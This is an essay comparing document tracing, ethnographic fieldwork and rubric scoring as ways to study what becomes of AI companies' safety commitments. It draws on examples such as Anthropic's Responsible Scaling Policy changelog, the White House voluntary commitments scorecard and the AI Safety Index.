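# Document tracing as a way to study AI safety commitments

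## AI safety commitments and the documents that carry them

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence, or by an organisation that buys it, to do or not do something in order to reduce harm. A company might promise to test whether a new model would help people build biological weapons, to hold the model back if the results are bad, or to let outsiders check the tests. Most of these promises concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly all of them are written in documents, such as a policy on a company's website, a pledge from an international summit, or a clause in a law or contract.

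Two years after publishing such a promise, a company may have kept, dropped or reworded it. A legislature may have copied it into a statute that also binds the company's competitors. Or the promise may remain on the website unchanged, with nobody assigned to carry it out. Finding the current text can take some work. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public list of the editions of its main safety policy, with marked-up comparisons for several of them, and the policy's changelog has nine entries between September 2023 and July 2026. Readers can use these records to see how the wording changed, but there is little public evidence on whether anyone at the company worked differently as a result. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the degree to which companies meet their voluntary commitments as an open gap in the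 evidence. They write that outside assessments remain limited, partly because companies publish little and no standardised external audit exists.

### Who writes the documents

Four kinds of organisation do most of the writing: AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and public buyers.

AI companies write frontier safety frameworks and system cards. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Much of a typical framework consists of what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. For example, a company may commit to tightening its security and monitoring use in real time if a model gives novices real help in making a biological weapon. The July edition of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing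 protections against chemical and biological misuse, including automated filters and checks on who gets exemptions from them. A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released in two forms. The Fable form has extra safeguards to stop it from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity.

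Legislatures and regulators write laws and codes of practice. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A code of practice is looser, since companies choose whether to sign it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission presents the code as a way for companies to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and says that the safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models.

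Standards bodies write technical standards, which set out in detail how to do or measure something. In Europe, two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee called JTC 21, where experts from industry, academia and civil society draft standards for the AI Act. The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. These are to be harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The standards cover what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, so there may be no harmonised standard that could include a frontier developer's promise about its most capable model.

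Public buyers are the ministries and agencies that buy AI with public money, a process called procurement. They write tenders, which invite companies to bid on stated conditions, and then contracts. For example, the US Department of Energy's letter *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) instructs the department's contracting officers to add a standard clause to purchases in which AI is a predominant part. Most of the clause concerns accuracy and political neutrality, but it also requires the seller to document its system's known risks and to give written notice before changing its safety policies in ways likely to affect the outputs the government uses.

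Documents of one kind regularly appear in documents of another. The department wrote its clause to carry out a White House instruction, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). In it, the budget director tells agencies to ask every seller of a large language model for its acceptable use policy and for a model, system or data card. A report that a company wrote for a product launch then goes into a government purchasing file, where an official may rely on it to decide whether the seller is eligible. Companies' frontier safety frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation in several places, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

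### Force and stall

When a commitment moves from one of these documents to another, it usually keeps its topic but may lose its force. Its force is what it binds someone to: who must do what, by when, who checks that they did it, and what the penalty is if they didn't.

A commitment can weaken even when most of its wording stays the same. Suppose a company's policy says, "The company will not deploy a model that fails its biological-weapons test," and a later edition says, "The company will consider not deploying a model that fails its biological-weapons test." A search for "company", "model" or "test" would find both sentences. Under the earlier wording, releasing a failed model is a breach, and anyone who knows the test result and the release date can recognise it. Under the later wording, the company may release the model as long as somebody first considered not doing so, and an outsider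 would need internal records, such as meeting minutes, to show that nobody had. Even the earlier wording set no deadline or penalty and named nobody to check the result.

A commitment can also weaken when its wording stays the same. If a company edits a different document to make its biological-weapons test easier to pass, its promise not to deploy a model that fails the test will apply to fewer models.

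Real documents differ in the same way, as Charnock and colleagues show by comparing wording on outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say that they will use external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI says that it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Each company decides when its condition is met. Signatories of the EU code, by contrast, commit to ensuring that qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. The Illinois law goes further on timing by requiring a yearly audit, but the auditor checks compliance with the statute and does not test models. On third-party risk testing, the passage of the law that Charnock and colleagues quote requires a developer to publish its approach, which is a weaker duty than having to adopt a particular one. Texts that look more official therefore do not always contain stronger commitments.

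A single document can contain statements that differ in how firmly they commit a company. In its policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Other commitments apply only if the company is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments but rather public goals", against which it will publicly grade itself. A reader who took every "will" in the policy as a promise would overestimate what the company has committed to, and might later wrongly accuse it of breaking its promises.

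The Department of Energy clause meets almost every part of the definition. It binds the contractor and, through a pass-down provision, subcontractors at every tier, though the department has for now exempted the contractors that manage and operate its own facilities. Officials who find a material failure can send a written notice and set a deadline for fixing it. If the contractor misses that deadline, they may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause has the most explicit penalties of the examples given here, though that does not indicate how important the commitment is. Its main subject is political neutrality, which frontier safety frameworks barely cover.

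A commitment stalls when no later document turns it into a duty, a test or a named person's task, even if its wording never changes. Suppose several companies pledge at a summit to share the results of dangerous-capability tests with governments. If no company policy then names the staff who will send the results, no agency specifies what it wants to receive, and no law or contract requires the sharing, the pledge has stalled, even though nobody has broken or withdrawn it. Stalls are hard to prove because a document that seems not to exist may be private, so a careful researcher says where she looked and treats the finding as provisional.

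### Ways of finding out

A survey asks many people the same questions and counts the answers. It supports claims about how common something is, such as what share of safety staff have read their employer's framework or believe that managers would delay a launch because of it. These claims are reliable only to the extent that the people who answered resemble the people the researcher wants to describe. That is hard to achieve in frontier AI, because a handful of companies employ most of the relevant staff, and those who feel free to reply may differ from those who do not. A survey also records what people say they think or do, rather than what they did.

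In an interview, the researcher talks with one person at a time, usually from a list of topics, and follows up on the answers. Interviews are good for learning about reasons and meanings. For example, someone who was there can explain that the drafters chose "consider" because the lawyers objected to "will not", which may not be recorded in any document. An interview is direct evidence of how that person understood events. Because memory fades and people protect their employers and themselves, a claim about the events themselves needs a second witness or a document to support it.

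Observation means being present while people work and recording what they do. It supports claims about conduct at a particular place and time, including things nobody would think to mention in an interview. It is also the most direct way to notice decoupling, the gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. Ethnography is the study of people's practices through long, close attention to their own setting and terms. Ethnographers may stay for months or years, and they normally combine watching with conversation and with reading whatever their hosts read and write. The nearest thing at frontier companies is the embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access to systems, staff and internal papers much as an employee would. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for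 four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. These evaluators come to examine models and safeguards, so the visit is closer to an inspection than to an ethnography, but they share the ethnographer's difficulty that the host sets the terms of entry.

A document trace is the record a researcher builds by following a document or clause from one organisation to the next and noting who made it, who used it and how it changed. It supports claims about wording, authorship, dates and order, for example that a phrase appeared in a company's policy in one year and in a state's law two years later. Others can check these claims against the same documents. The usual tool is version comparison, which means comparing two editions to find what was added, removed or reworded. A trace provides much weaker evidence of motives, and it can't extend beyond the available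 documents.

Public-records requests can sometimes get a researcher past that stopping point. Under freedom-of-information laws, such as the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a public body for documents it holds, and the body must release them or give a legal ground for refusing. Common grounds are national security, trade secrets and the privacy of internal deliberation, and the released pages may arrive late and with passages blacked out. These laws generally don't cover a private company's own files, but they can cover what the company has sent to a government, so regulators and public buyers are useful places to ask. Under the Department of Energy's clause, for instance, a contractor hands over summaries of its bias tests only when an official requests them. If a researcher asked the department for those summaries and learned that it held none, there would be some reason to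 think that no official had requested them, although poor filing would produce the same reply.

### Three positions

Researchers who want to know what became of a commitment disagree about which of these tools should be the main one. Some favour document tracing and argue that a researcher should study the documents as an ethnographer studies a village, observing who handles them and what happens at each handover.

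Advocates of rubric scoring would grade the documents, or the conduct that companies disclose, against a fixed list of criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. Because the criteria are the same for every company, a reader can compare companies and repeat the exercise a year later. Someone who traces documents would reply that a fixed list covers only what its makers thought of in advance, and that a high score for a sentence is weak evidence of whether anybody uses it.

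One reason to start with documents is that anyone can read a published policy, including people the company would rather not talk to, whereas a company can refuse interviews and observation. The remaining objection is that researchers should start by interviewing or observing the people concerned. Charnock and colleagues give a version of this argument when they say that many risks depend on a developer's internal systems and practices, which outsiders can hardly assess from shareable material alone.

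The dispute over tools reflects a disagreement about where to find a commitment: in its wording, in its passage from one organisation to another, or in what staff do when a model fails a test. The answer affects what counts as evidence that a commitment has weakened, and whom to believe when a policy records a review that an engineer says did not happen. When a law repeats a company's phrase, a tracer might look for the drafts to establish whether the company influenced the law, an interviewer would ask the drafters, and a scorer could reasonably say that a rubric does not measure influence.

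## The case for following documents as fieldwork

Researchers who favour document tracing think that people at a company or a ministry often make a decision partly by writing the document, whereas the ordinary view is that the document reports a decision already made. Staff later act on the document rather than on anybody's memory of the meeting. *Documents and Bureaucracy* (Hull 2012), a review of anthropological research, goes further and argues that documents, as well as serving as tools, help to make up an organisation's rules, knowledge and results, and even the organisation itself.

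A company's policy might forbid releasing a model until a named officer has approved a report on its dangerous capabilities. When the officer meets to decide, she can only approve or reject the report she is given. If the report's template has a heading for biological weapons and none for persuasion, the meeting will probably be about biological weapons. A researcher who goes straight to the report's findings will miss the effect of its headings. Hull cites the historian Ben Kafka's remark that scholars have learned a great deal by looking through paperwork but have seldom stopped to look at it.

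The sociologist Max Weber, whose account of bureaucracy most later writers start from, would have accepted only part of this. He wrote that the modern office depends on its files. But he dismissed the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin's view that the French Revolution failed because the revolutionaries got rid of people rather than records. Weber thought officials would keep following rules out of habit even without the records. If he was right, engineers who are used to testing models would keep testing them even if somebody deleted the policy, and a new policy would change little at a company without that habit.

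Document tracing can withstand this objection because it relies on a weaker claim than Hull's, that enough of the work passes through documents for their path to show who had to do what. It is hard for outsiders to know whether this is true of a frontier AI company, where a good deal of the work may happen in chat messages and conversation.

### Texts in many places at once

The sociologist Dorothy Smith developed a similar idea into a research method she named institutional ethnography. She told Carroll (2010), in *You Are Here*, that it began partly when a student described the trouble of lining up to register for courses and asked how sociology would explain it. Smith realised that the sociology she had learned did not explain how organisations work for the people in them, and she resolved to start from actual people and what they do.

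Ethnographers turned to texts because much of what people do at work originates somewhere they never see. In *Texts and the ontology of organizations and institutions* (2001), Smith argued that ethnographers can get past the limits of observation by studying how texts regulate and authorise people's activities. An ethnographer who sits with a safety team in San Francisco cannot also watch officials in Brussels, but she can see the team filling in a form whose headings those officials wrote.

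This works only if the same text turns up in many places. Spinuzzi (2017), in notes on one of Smith's books, quotes her view that "ruling relations", her term for the institutions that direct people's lives from a distance, depend on the fact that texts can be copied. Smith also compares reading to a peculiar conversation in which the text stays the same however many times people read it. Spinuzzi doubts that this description is adequate by the standards of the theorists of language and mind Smith draws on. The doubt is also fair for safety commitments, because two engineers can read "as appropriate" in the same policy and do different things, and a researcher could not detect the difference from the text alone.

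Smith's own remedy was to look at what people do before and after they read. Stanley (2018), in *Working with Dorothy Smith*, describes this as the "act-text-act" sequence and applies it to letters that white South Africans wrote between the 1770s and the 1970s. For each letter, Stanley considers the wider context, the situation that prompted it, the letter itself, the responses and what followed. A safety clause can have the same kind of history, in which an official makes a request, a company writes a sentence and an engineer runs a test. Stanley also lists Smith's idea of "boss texts", which set the terms that other texts have to fit. A statute sets the terms for a company's policy, which in turn sets them for a test report.

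### Copies that stay the same and policies that change

Latour, in *Visualisation and Cognition* (1986), traced part of the power of modern science to paper and print, which let records travel without changing. Scientists can read the same numbers on a chart from another laboratory, pass the claim on, and compare records from distant places side by side. Freeman and Maybin, in *documents, practices and policy*, extend the argument to government, where one message can reach officials in many distant offices and their successors can still refer to it years later. They add that electronic files move more easily and can, in some circumstances, also change more easily. If a company edits a commitment on its website and keeps no copy of the old page, a researcher needs somebody else's archive to show that the wording changed.

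Anthropologists' traditional model of fieldwork, associated with Bronisław Malinowski, was a long stay in one community. In *Multi-sited Ethnography*, Marcus looks back on his 1995 proposal that researchers could instead follow something from place to place, such as a product on its way to buyers, a network of migrants or an idea. He reports that his colleagues worried mainly about dilution, since a researcher who divides her time among five places may know none of them well. They also feared that ethnographers would study institutions and experts instead of everyday life, though that is not much of a drawback for research on AI safety commitments.

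Marcus answered the first worry by saying that a researcher may study some places "thickly" and others "thinly", provided that the project's design justifies the difference. Poor access does not justify it. This standard is hard to meet in research on frontier AI. If a standards committee admits a researcher and a company turns them away, the researcher will be tempted to decide afterwards that the committee was the important place to study.

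He also came to think that his 1995 version was too conventional, because the researcher followed a process already mapped in the academic literature. He now prefers to start by working closely with an insider, whose understanding of the problem suggests where to go next. At an AI company, this might be a compliance officer who knows which internal checklist the public policy feeds into, which a researcher could not learn from published citations.

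Geographers who study city government took up the idea of following and found that policies usually change as they move. McCann and Ward, in *Assembling urbanism*, cite Jamie Peck and Nik Theodore among those who moved the field from the "transfer" of policies to their "mobility and mutation". "Transfer" suggests that a policy arrives intact. One of McCann and Ward's examples is the Business Improvement District, a scheme in which local businesses pay for extra services in their area. It left Toronto in 1970 and entered the UK in 2001 as a different policy. To study such changes, some geographers extend a single case study to all the places a policy passes through. McCann and Ward favour what the anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright named "studying through", which means following a policy from its source to the people it affects, even if the people at the two ends have never heard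 of each other. The researcher can work forwards from the policy's origin or backwards from where it ended up.

Latour's unchanging records and the geographers' changing policies are compatible. A file can travel intact to a second organisation, where people read it and write a new one that suits them better. The fixed copies let a researcher date the change and identify who made it. An exact copy is also informative, since it may mean that the second organisation lacked the time, expertise or wish to rethink the clause.

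### Who writes, who signs and who reads

A document's authority comes only partly from its content. *The file* (Hull, 2003), a study of a bureaucracy in Islamabad, describes how officials use files in a ritual that builds the authority of the whole bureaucracy. Hull's later review adds that an irregular route through the offices can change who really takes part in a decision. In the nineteenth-century British Empire, office rules prescribed the kinds of papers that staff of each rank could read, draft and write. A tracer who knows who handled a policy, and in what order, may therefore learn something about a decision that the final wording leaves out.

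As Hull reports, the anthropologist Annelise Riles argued that negotiators at a United Nations conference judged their success less by whether the document conveyed what they wanted than by whether it had the right form. Freeman and Maybin quote her on the 1995 women's conference in Beijing, where delegates picked out key "language" from one document to put into the next. Something similar may happen with declarations from AI summits. A phrase can survive from one to the next because tired drafters need wording that everyone has already accepted, so seeing it three times doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's commitment has deepened.

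Freeman and Maybin's review applies most directly to policy. Starting from 857 references, they reviewed articles on government documents and found that about four-fifths of their sample dealt with what the documents proposed, about a seventh analysed the language, and only a small remainder looked at how people produce and use the documents. Policy research therefore usually omits most of what someone tracing a document wants to know.

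They also distinguish authoring from writing. A minister may issue a report and take responsibility for it without drafting much of it. Sir Douglas Black, who chaired a British inquiry into health inequalities, recalled, "We did what I've always done, got other people to do it". Officials can also use a document without reading it, because it comes to stand for what people think it says. A manager might defend a launch by pointing out that the company has a safety framework she has never opened. The framework has then had an effect that a researcher couldn't work out by studying its clauses.

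Hull himself warns against assuming that documents and organisational order fit together closely. He cites a study of checks on people who set up companies offshore. The checks slowed incorporation, and the paperwork showed that somebody had taken reasonable steps to identify the people behind the companies, but it did not identify them accurately. A report on an AI model's safety tests could likewise show diligence without settling whether the model is safe.

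### From clause to trail

Freeman and Maybin admit that an ethnography of the document still needed a detailed account of its methods. Others have since supplied much of that account. Kristin Asdal and Hilde Reinertsen, of TIK, a research centre at the University of Oslo, set out what they call practice-oriented document analysis in the textbook *Doing Document Analysis* (2022). Two medical anthropologists in Australia published a guide to "ethnographic document analysis" in the journal *Qualitative Research* in 2025. Data & Society, an American research institute, has published a shorter guide, *A Guide to Investigating the Datafied State Through Documents*. Together with the theory, these works suggest a six-step procedure.

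A tracer begins by choosing a clause that places a duty on somebody and has wording distinctive enough to recognise elsewhere. A phrase like "as appropriate" is too common. The question about the clause should be open. The two anthropologists give the example of a study that asks how effectively a hospital meets the care needs of its kidney patients, as measured by satisfaction and clinical outcomes. Anyone who asks this has already decided what care is and how to measure it. The anthropologists would start by asking how the hospital and the patients deal with each other through documents. For a safety clause, "What have people done with this promise?" allows more answers than "Did the company comply?"

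The second step is to follow citations and mentions in both directions. A policy cites a standard, a consultation response quotes the policy, and a tender asks for a document that the policy introduced. For each link, it helps to record the date, the organisations and the kind of connection, because a direct quotation is much better evidence of borrowing than a shared topic. The two anthropologists recommend changing the search terms as the researcher learns what people in the field call things. They prefer reading a small collection closely to assembling a complete one. Following links favours documents that cite each other, which matters for any later claim about influence.

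The researcher then compares versions of the document. Software will find every altered word, but the researcher still has to decide which alterations change the force of the commitment. It is also useful to track how a term changes across different kinds of document. The 2025 guide gives an invented case in which residents worry about pollution in their water. As their complaint passes from one document to another, technical and legal talk of "claims" replaces their own account of the harm. A safety promise could change in a similar way between a researcher's blog post and a contract.

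The fourth step is to put the same questions to each document in the trail. Adapted from Data & Society's list, they are:

- Who wrote it, who signed it, and what does the signature certify?
- Did a law or another document require it, and what event led to that requirement?
- What does the finished document complete or bring about?
- Who consults it afterwards, on what occasions, and with what consequences?
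- How do people's uses of it depart from its intended purpose?

The answers depend on the kind of document, and researchers have to learn how to read each kind. Data & Society gives the example of patents. Large technology firms patent many ideas they never intend to build, so an outsider may be wrong to assume that a patented invention exists or that the company plans to sell it. System cards can probably be misread in their own ways, since their writers may not have had government purchasing officers in mind.

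Researchers also need to record silences, such as blacked-out passages, affected people who are never mentioned, and documents that should exist but can't be found. One of the two anthropologists studied workers who blamed their injuries on emissions from a mine site. Their employer would not give the workers' lawyers a report on the site's suitability, and claimed it had long since been lost or destroyed. One of the workers, a junior manager, then found the report on his own desk, in a pile of books propping up his computer. It showed that the site was unsuitable because the weather would carry toxic fumes towards workers and neighbours.

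Delay can be deliberate. Pigg, Erikson and Inglis (2018), in *Document/ation*, describe "sitting on the paperwork" as a habit of experienced bureaucrats who can't risk refusing something openly but don't want to authorise it. A safety commitment that stalls in this way leaves a gap in the document trail, but so does one that everybody forgot, and a researcher can't tell from the gap alone which happened.

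Finally, the researcher goes to where people use the document. McCann and Ward say they have ended up doing fieldwork at conferences, site visits, walking tours, informal dinners and hotel bars, among other places. The equivalent for a safety framework might be a release meeting, a drafting session or a procurement office. Data & Society describe a courtroom study that shows why this step is needed. In that study, defendants' risk scores sat near the bottom of the judges' piles of papers.

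### Six concepts and eight areas of attention

Asdal and Reinertsen organise their method around six concepts. The table applies each of them to a frontier safety framework.

| Concept | Questions about a frontier safety framework |
|---|---|
| Sites | Where do people come across it: on a website, in a regulator's files, in a release meeting? |
| Tools | What do people use it to do, such as delay a launch or reassure a customer? |
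| Work | Whose labour goes into writing it, keeping it current and carrying it out? |
| Texts | How do its wording, layout and genre affect what readers take it to promise? |
| Issues | Which problem does it define, and how does that definition change? |
| Movements | Where does it go next, and what else changes when it arrives? |

The 2025 guide lists eight areas of attention. A researcher looks for contradictions in a document and doesn't explain them away. She also considers the stories it tells, what it leaves out, its visual form, its tone and mood, and the history of its terms. Her notes should be detailed enough to convey the context as well as the content. The last area is the document's "social life", or where it goes and who handles it, which largely overlaps with Asdal and Reinertsen's sites and movements. But most of the eight areas concern what a careful reader notices on the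 page, whereas only one of Asdal and Reinertsen's six concepts is directly about text.

Some of this close reading could be useful for studying AI policies. The guide cites Ilana Feldman's study of British and Egyptian rule in Gaza, where officials' letters about policy followed conventions of politeness that hid disagreement. The officials knew the public might see the letters. Companies write their frameworks for publication, so a tracer should expect the frameworks to show less disagreement than there was among the staff who argued over them. Mood is a more doubtful category, because in the guide's method the researcher attends to the emotions a document stirs in her, and a second researcher has no obvious way to check them.

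### Whether reading alone can count as ethnography

The two anthropologists think it can. Their method is meant for studies that use only documents as well as those that add interviews or observation. In their view, the reading is ethnographic when the researcher returns to the same documents many times, tries to understand them in their own terms, and considers how her own position affects what she sees. They liken this to what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called "deep hanging out".

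Smith held that researchers must examine texts as they coordinate people's activities, so the activities have to be part of the study. Isiaka (2025) explains in *Doing Sociology With People* that the "ethnography" in institutional ethnography is a commitment to people and to discovering how things actually work. Data & Society warns that researchers who read a document without knowing when and where people handle it get a flattened understanding. Marcus writes of fieldwork in general that "when its conditions cannot be produced, its virtues are counterfeit".

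Some researchers take positions in between. Murray's *Text, process, discourse*, which draws on a five-year study of audits of UK universities, places text analysis on a spectrum according to how closely it focuses on the text itself, with close analysis of one or a few texts at one end and mapping a whole process that runs through texts further along. Asdal and Reinertsen combine ethnography with archival research and ways of reading from the humanities, so they have less need to defend the label.

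How much a researcher can learn about the way documents were used depends largely on what was kept. The 2025 guide mentions Australian state records on Aboriginal children whom officials had taken from their families. Parents wrote to ask for their children back, and officials wrote comments such as "no reply necessary" in the margins of those letters. A researcher can see from these pages how an official treated a letter without having met the official. With a published safety framework, the public sees only the final copy. The drafts, comments and approval emails stay inside the company, so reading alone reveals much less about use than it can in a good archive. A study based only on public PDFs could still be valuable, but calling it ethnography would be misleading, because readers would reasonably assume that the researcher had some evidence of what people did.

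### The steps on one page

The internal governance page in the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful short example. It includes a clause on how the policy may change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can choose some of the directors. The company commits to updating the public version before any change takes effect and recording the differences in a changelog.

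Comparing versions leads back to the first edition, from September 2023, which already required board approval for changes, after consultation with the trust. It also committed the company to noting updates before putting them into practice. The 2024 clause specifies who proposes a change and adds the changelog. This makes changes easier to trace but gives nobody new power to stop them. A full trace would continue through the later entries in the changelog.

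The clause names offices rather than people. In Freeman and Maybin's terms, it identifies who authorises the policy but not who writes it. No US law required a company to publish such a policy in October 2024, so the obligation to have a revision process came from the company's own earlier edition and its voluntary pledges. The board's approval completes the internal decision, but the company must publish the new rules before they can apply. The same page also indicates who consults the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer must interpret it, review major contracts for consistency with it and receive reports of violations. These duties are the best leads on the page because each should produce further documents, such as a contract review or a record of a complaint.

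The clause also sets no minimum time between publishing a change and applying it, and it doesn't cover what happens if the trust objects. "In consultation with" could describe a long negotiation or a brief email. To find out, a researcher would need board papers, an interview with someone who was there, or permission to sit in on the next revision. Without any of these, the researcher has only the changelog, which records what the company altered but not who argued against it.

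No published ethnography appears to follow AI safety documents across several kinds of organisation. The nearest models are Richard Harper's study of the "careers" of documents inside the International Monetary Fund, Riles's study of United Nations negotiators, and McCann and Ward's work following policies from city to city. All of them worked largely on public or international bodies, which tend to keep formal files and circulate drafts among many parties. Frontier AI companies are younger and more private, so some of the steps that worked in those bodies may not work in the companies.

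## The case for scoring documents against fixed criteria

Tracing one clause through several organisations can take a researcher months, and the findings are mostly about that clause. A legislator deciding whether voluntary promises are enough wants to know about all the leading companies before the vote. Rubric scoring suits the legislator better because it asks the same questions about every company, so differences in the questions can't explain differences in the scores.

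Without fixed criteria, comparison is difficult even when companies cooperate. The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7-backed scheme, invites AI developers to describe how they manage risk and gives them a lot of freedom in how they report this. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) looked at the first round of reports and found that this freedom allowed a varied group of organisations to take part but made the reports harder to compare.

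Other people can also check the scoring by repeating it. The result is a number, which a minister can quote in a speech more easily than an ethnographer's interpretation of a changelog.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models before release (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do, but nobody set up a way to check whether they kept these promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave them 480 scores to assign across the sixteen companies.

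The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses. An AI search service helped them find documents, but they reviewed the sources themselves. Two of them independently scored all 480 items, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team discussed the rest until they settled on a score for each.

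One indicator comes from the commitment on model weights, in which the companies promised "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", a way to notice employees who might steal or leak the weights. Anthropic got a 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Adobe got a 0 because the scorers found no relevant evidence. Amazon also got a 0, with a note that they had found no evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models, though Amazon may well watch for insider threats across the whole company. Anthropic's 1 rests on a statement in its own policy, which is weak evidence that the programme is "robust".

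The companies' mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The scores also showed a difference between groups of companies, which a close reading of one company's policy could not have shown. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Part of the gap comes from the criteria, since Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for sharing information largely because they belonged to the forum. But this affects only two of the 30 indicators, or about seven percentage points, so most of the gap remains.

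Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with a mean of 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its body. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, a data analytics company. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero on this commitment, but the chart of individual scores gives it all three points. The overall mean rounds to 53% either way. Readers can find the mistake because Wang and colleagues published every score, which is a good argument for their method.

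Uniform criteria fit some companies poorly. The highest-scoring commitment, at 92.2%, covered watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made audio and images. Half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those got full marks by default. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way. But some signatories were expected to secure model weights even though they largely don't develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor future commitments to what each company does. That would make individual scores more meaningful, but companies with different commitments would be harder to compare.

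### Grading the frameworks themselves

Wang and colleagues scored what companies reported doing. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored only what twelve companies had written in their frontier safety frameworks. They excluded system cards and research papers, partly because larger companies publish more and would have had an unfair advantage, and partly because a practice described once in a paper may have been an experiment that the company has since dropped.

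Stelling and colleagues adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A 0 means the company's framework doesn't mention the subject, and a 50 means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The team published quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores.

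A rubric that scores firm promises higher than discretionary ones can detect when a commitment weakens. For example, a company that changed "will not deploy" to "will consider not deploying" would lose marks. Stelling and colleagues report that some companies' commitments did weaken between editions, without a clear justification.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Almost no company got any marks for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

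Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best combination would score 75%. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored 0%. This may be the study's most useful result for a regulator, because a company can't easily call a measure impractical when a competitor has already committed to it. But this assumes that the provisions would work together and that companies can do what they have written.

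Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. They also chose a deliberately ambitious benchmark, from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it has done a third of what would make its models safe. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold that it had set far too high, or for making a promise that it later broke. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

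Scorers can have ties to the companies they score. SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The paper discloses this, and anyone who suspects favouritism can look up the reasoning behind each of G42's scores.

### An index with a questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the summer edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators that range from whistleblowing policies to safety benchmark results. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about. The experts had no fixed weights, so each could decide which indicators mattered most within an area. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

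This makes the index harder to repeat than the two studies above. Another panel could weigh the same evidence differently and be unable to tell where it disagreed with the first. But experts can respond to things that a fixed formula would miss. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework, but reviewers raised their grades in that area slightly because both have dedicated safety teams.

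Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI scored 2.28 points, which is listed as a C in the report's table and a C+ in its text.

The institute also emailed the companies a questionnaire with 35 questions, mostly on subjects they publish little about, such as whistleblower protection and the independence of outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in every earlier edition. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't reply loses credit for that and may lose more because the reviewers have less evidence about it. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but reviewers also criticised its testing and its conduct, so its failure to answer may not explain the fall.

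The index is the study behind WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a July public radio item that NPR stations carried. The headline refers to the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Finding this required comparing older policies with newer ones. There is little sign of it in the overall grades, which average so many indicators that they can hide a retreat on one important pledge. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades from the previous edition, and Meta's went up.

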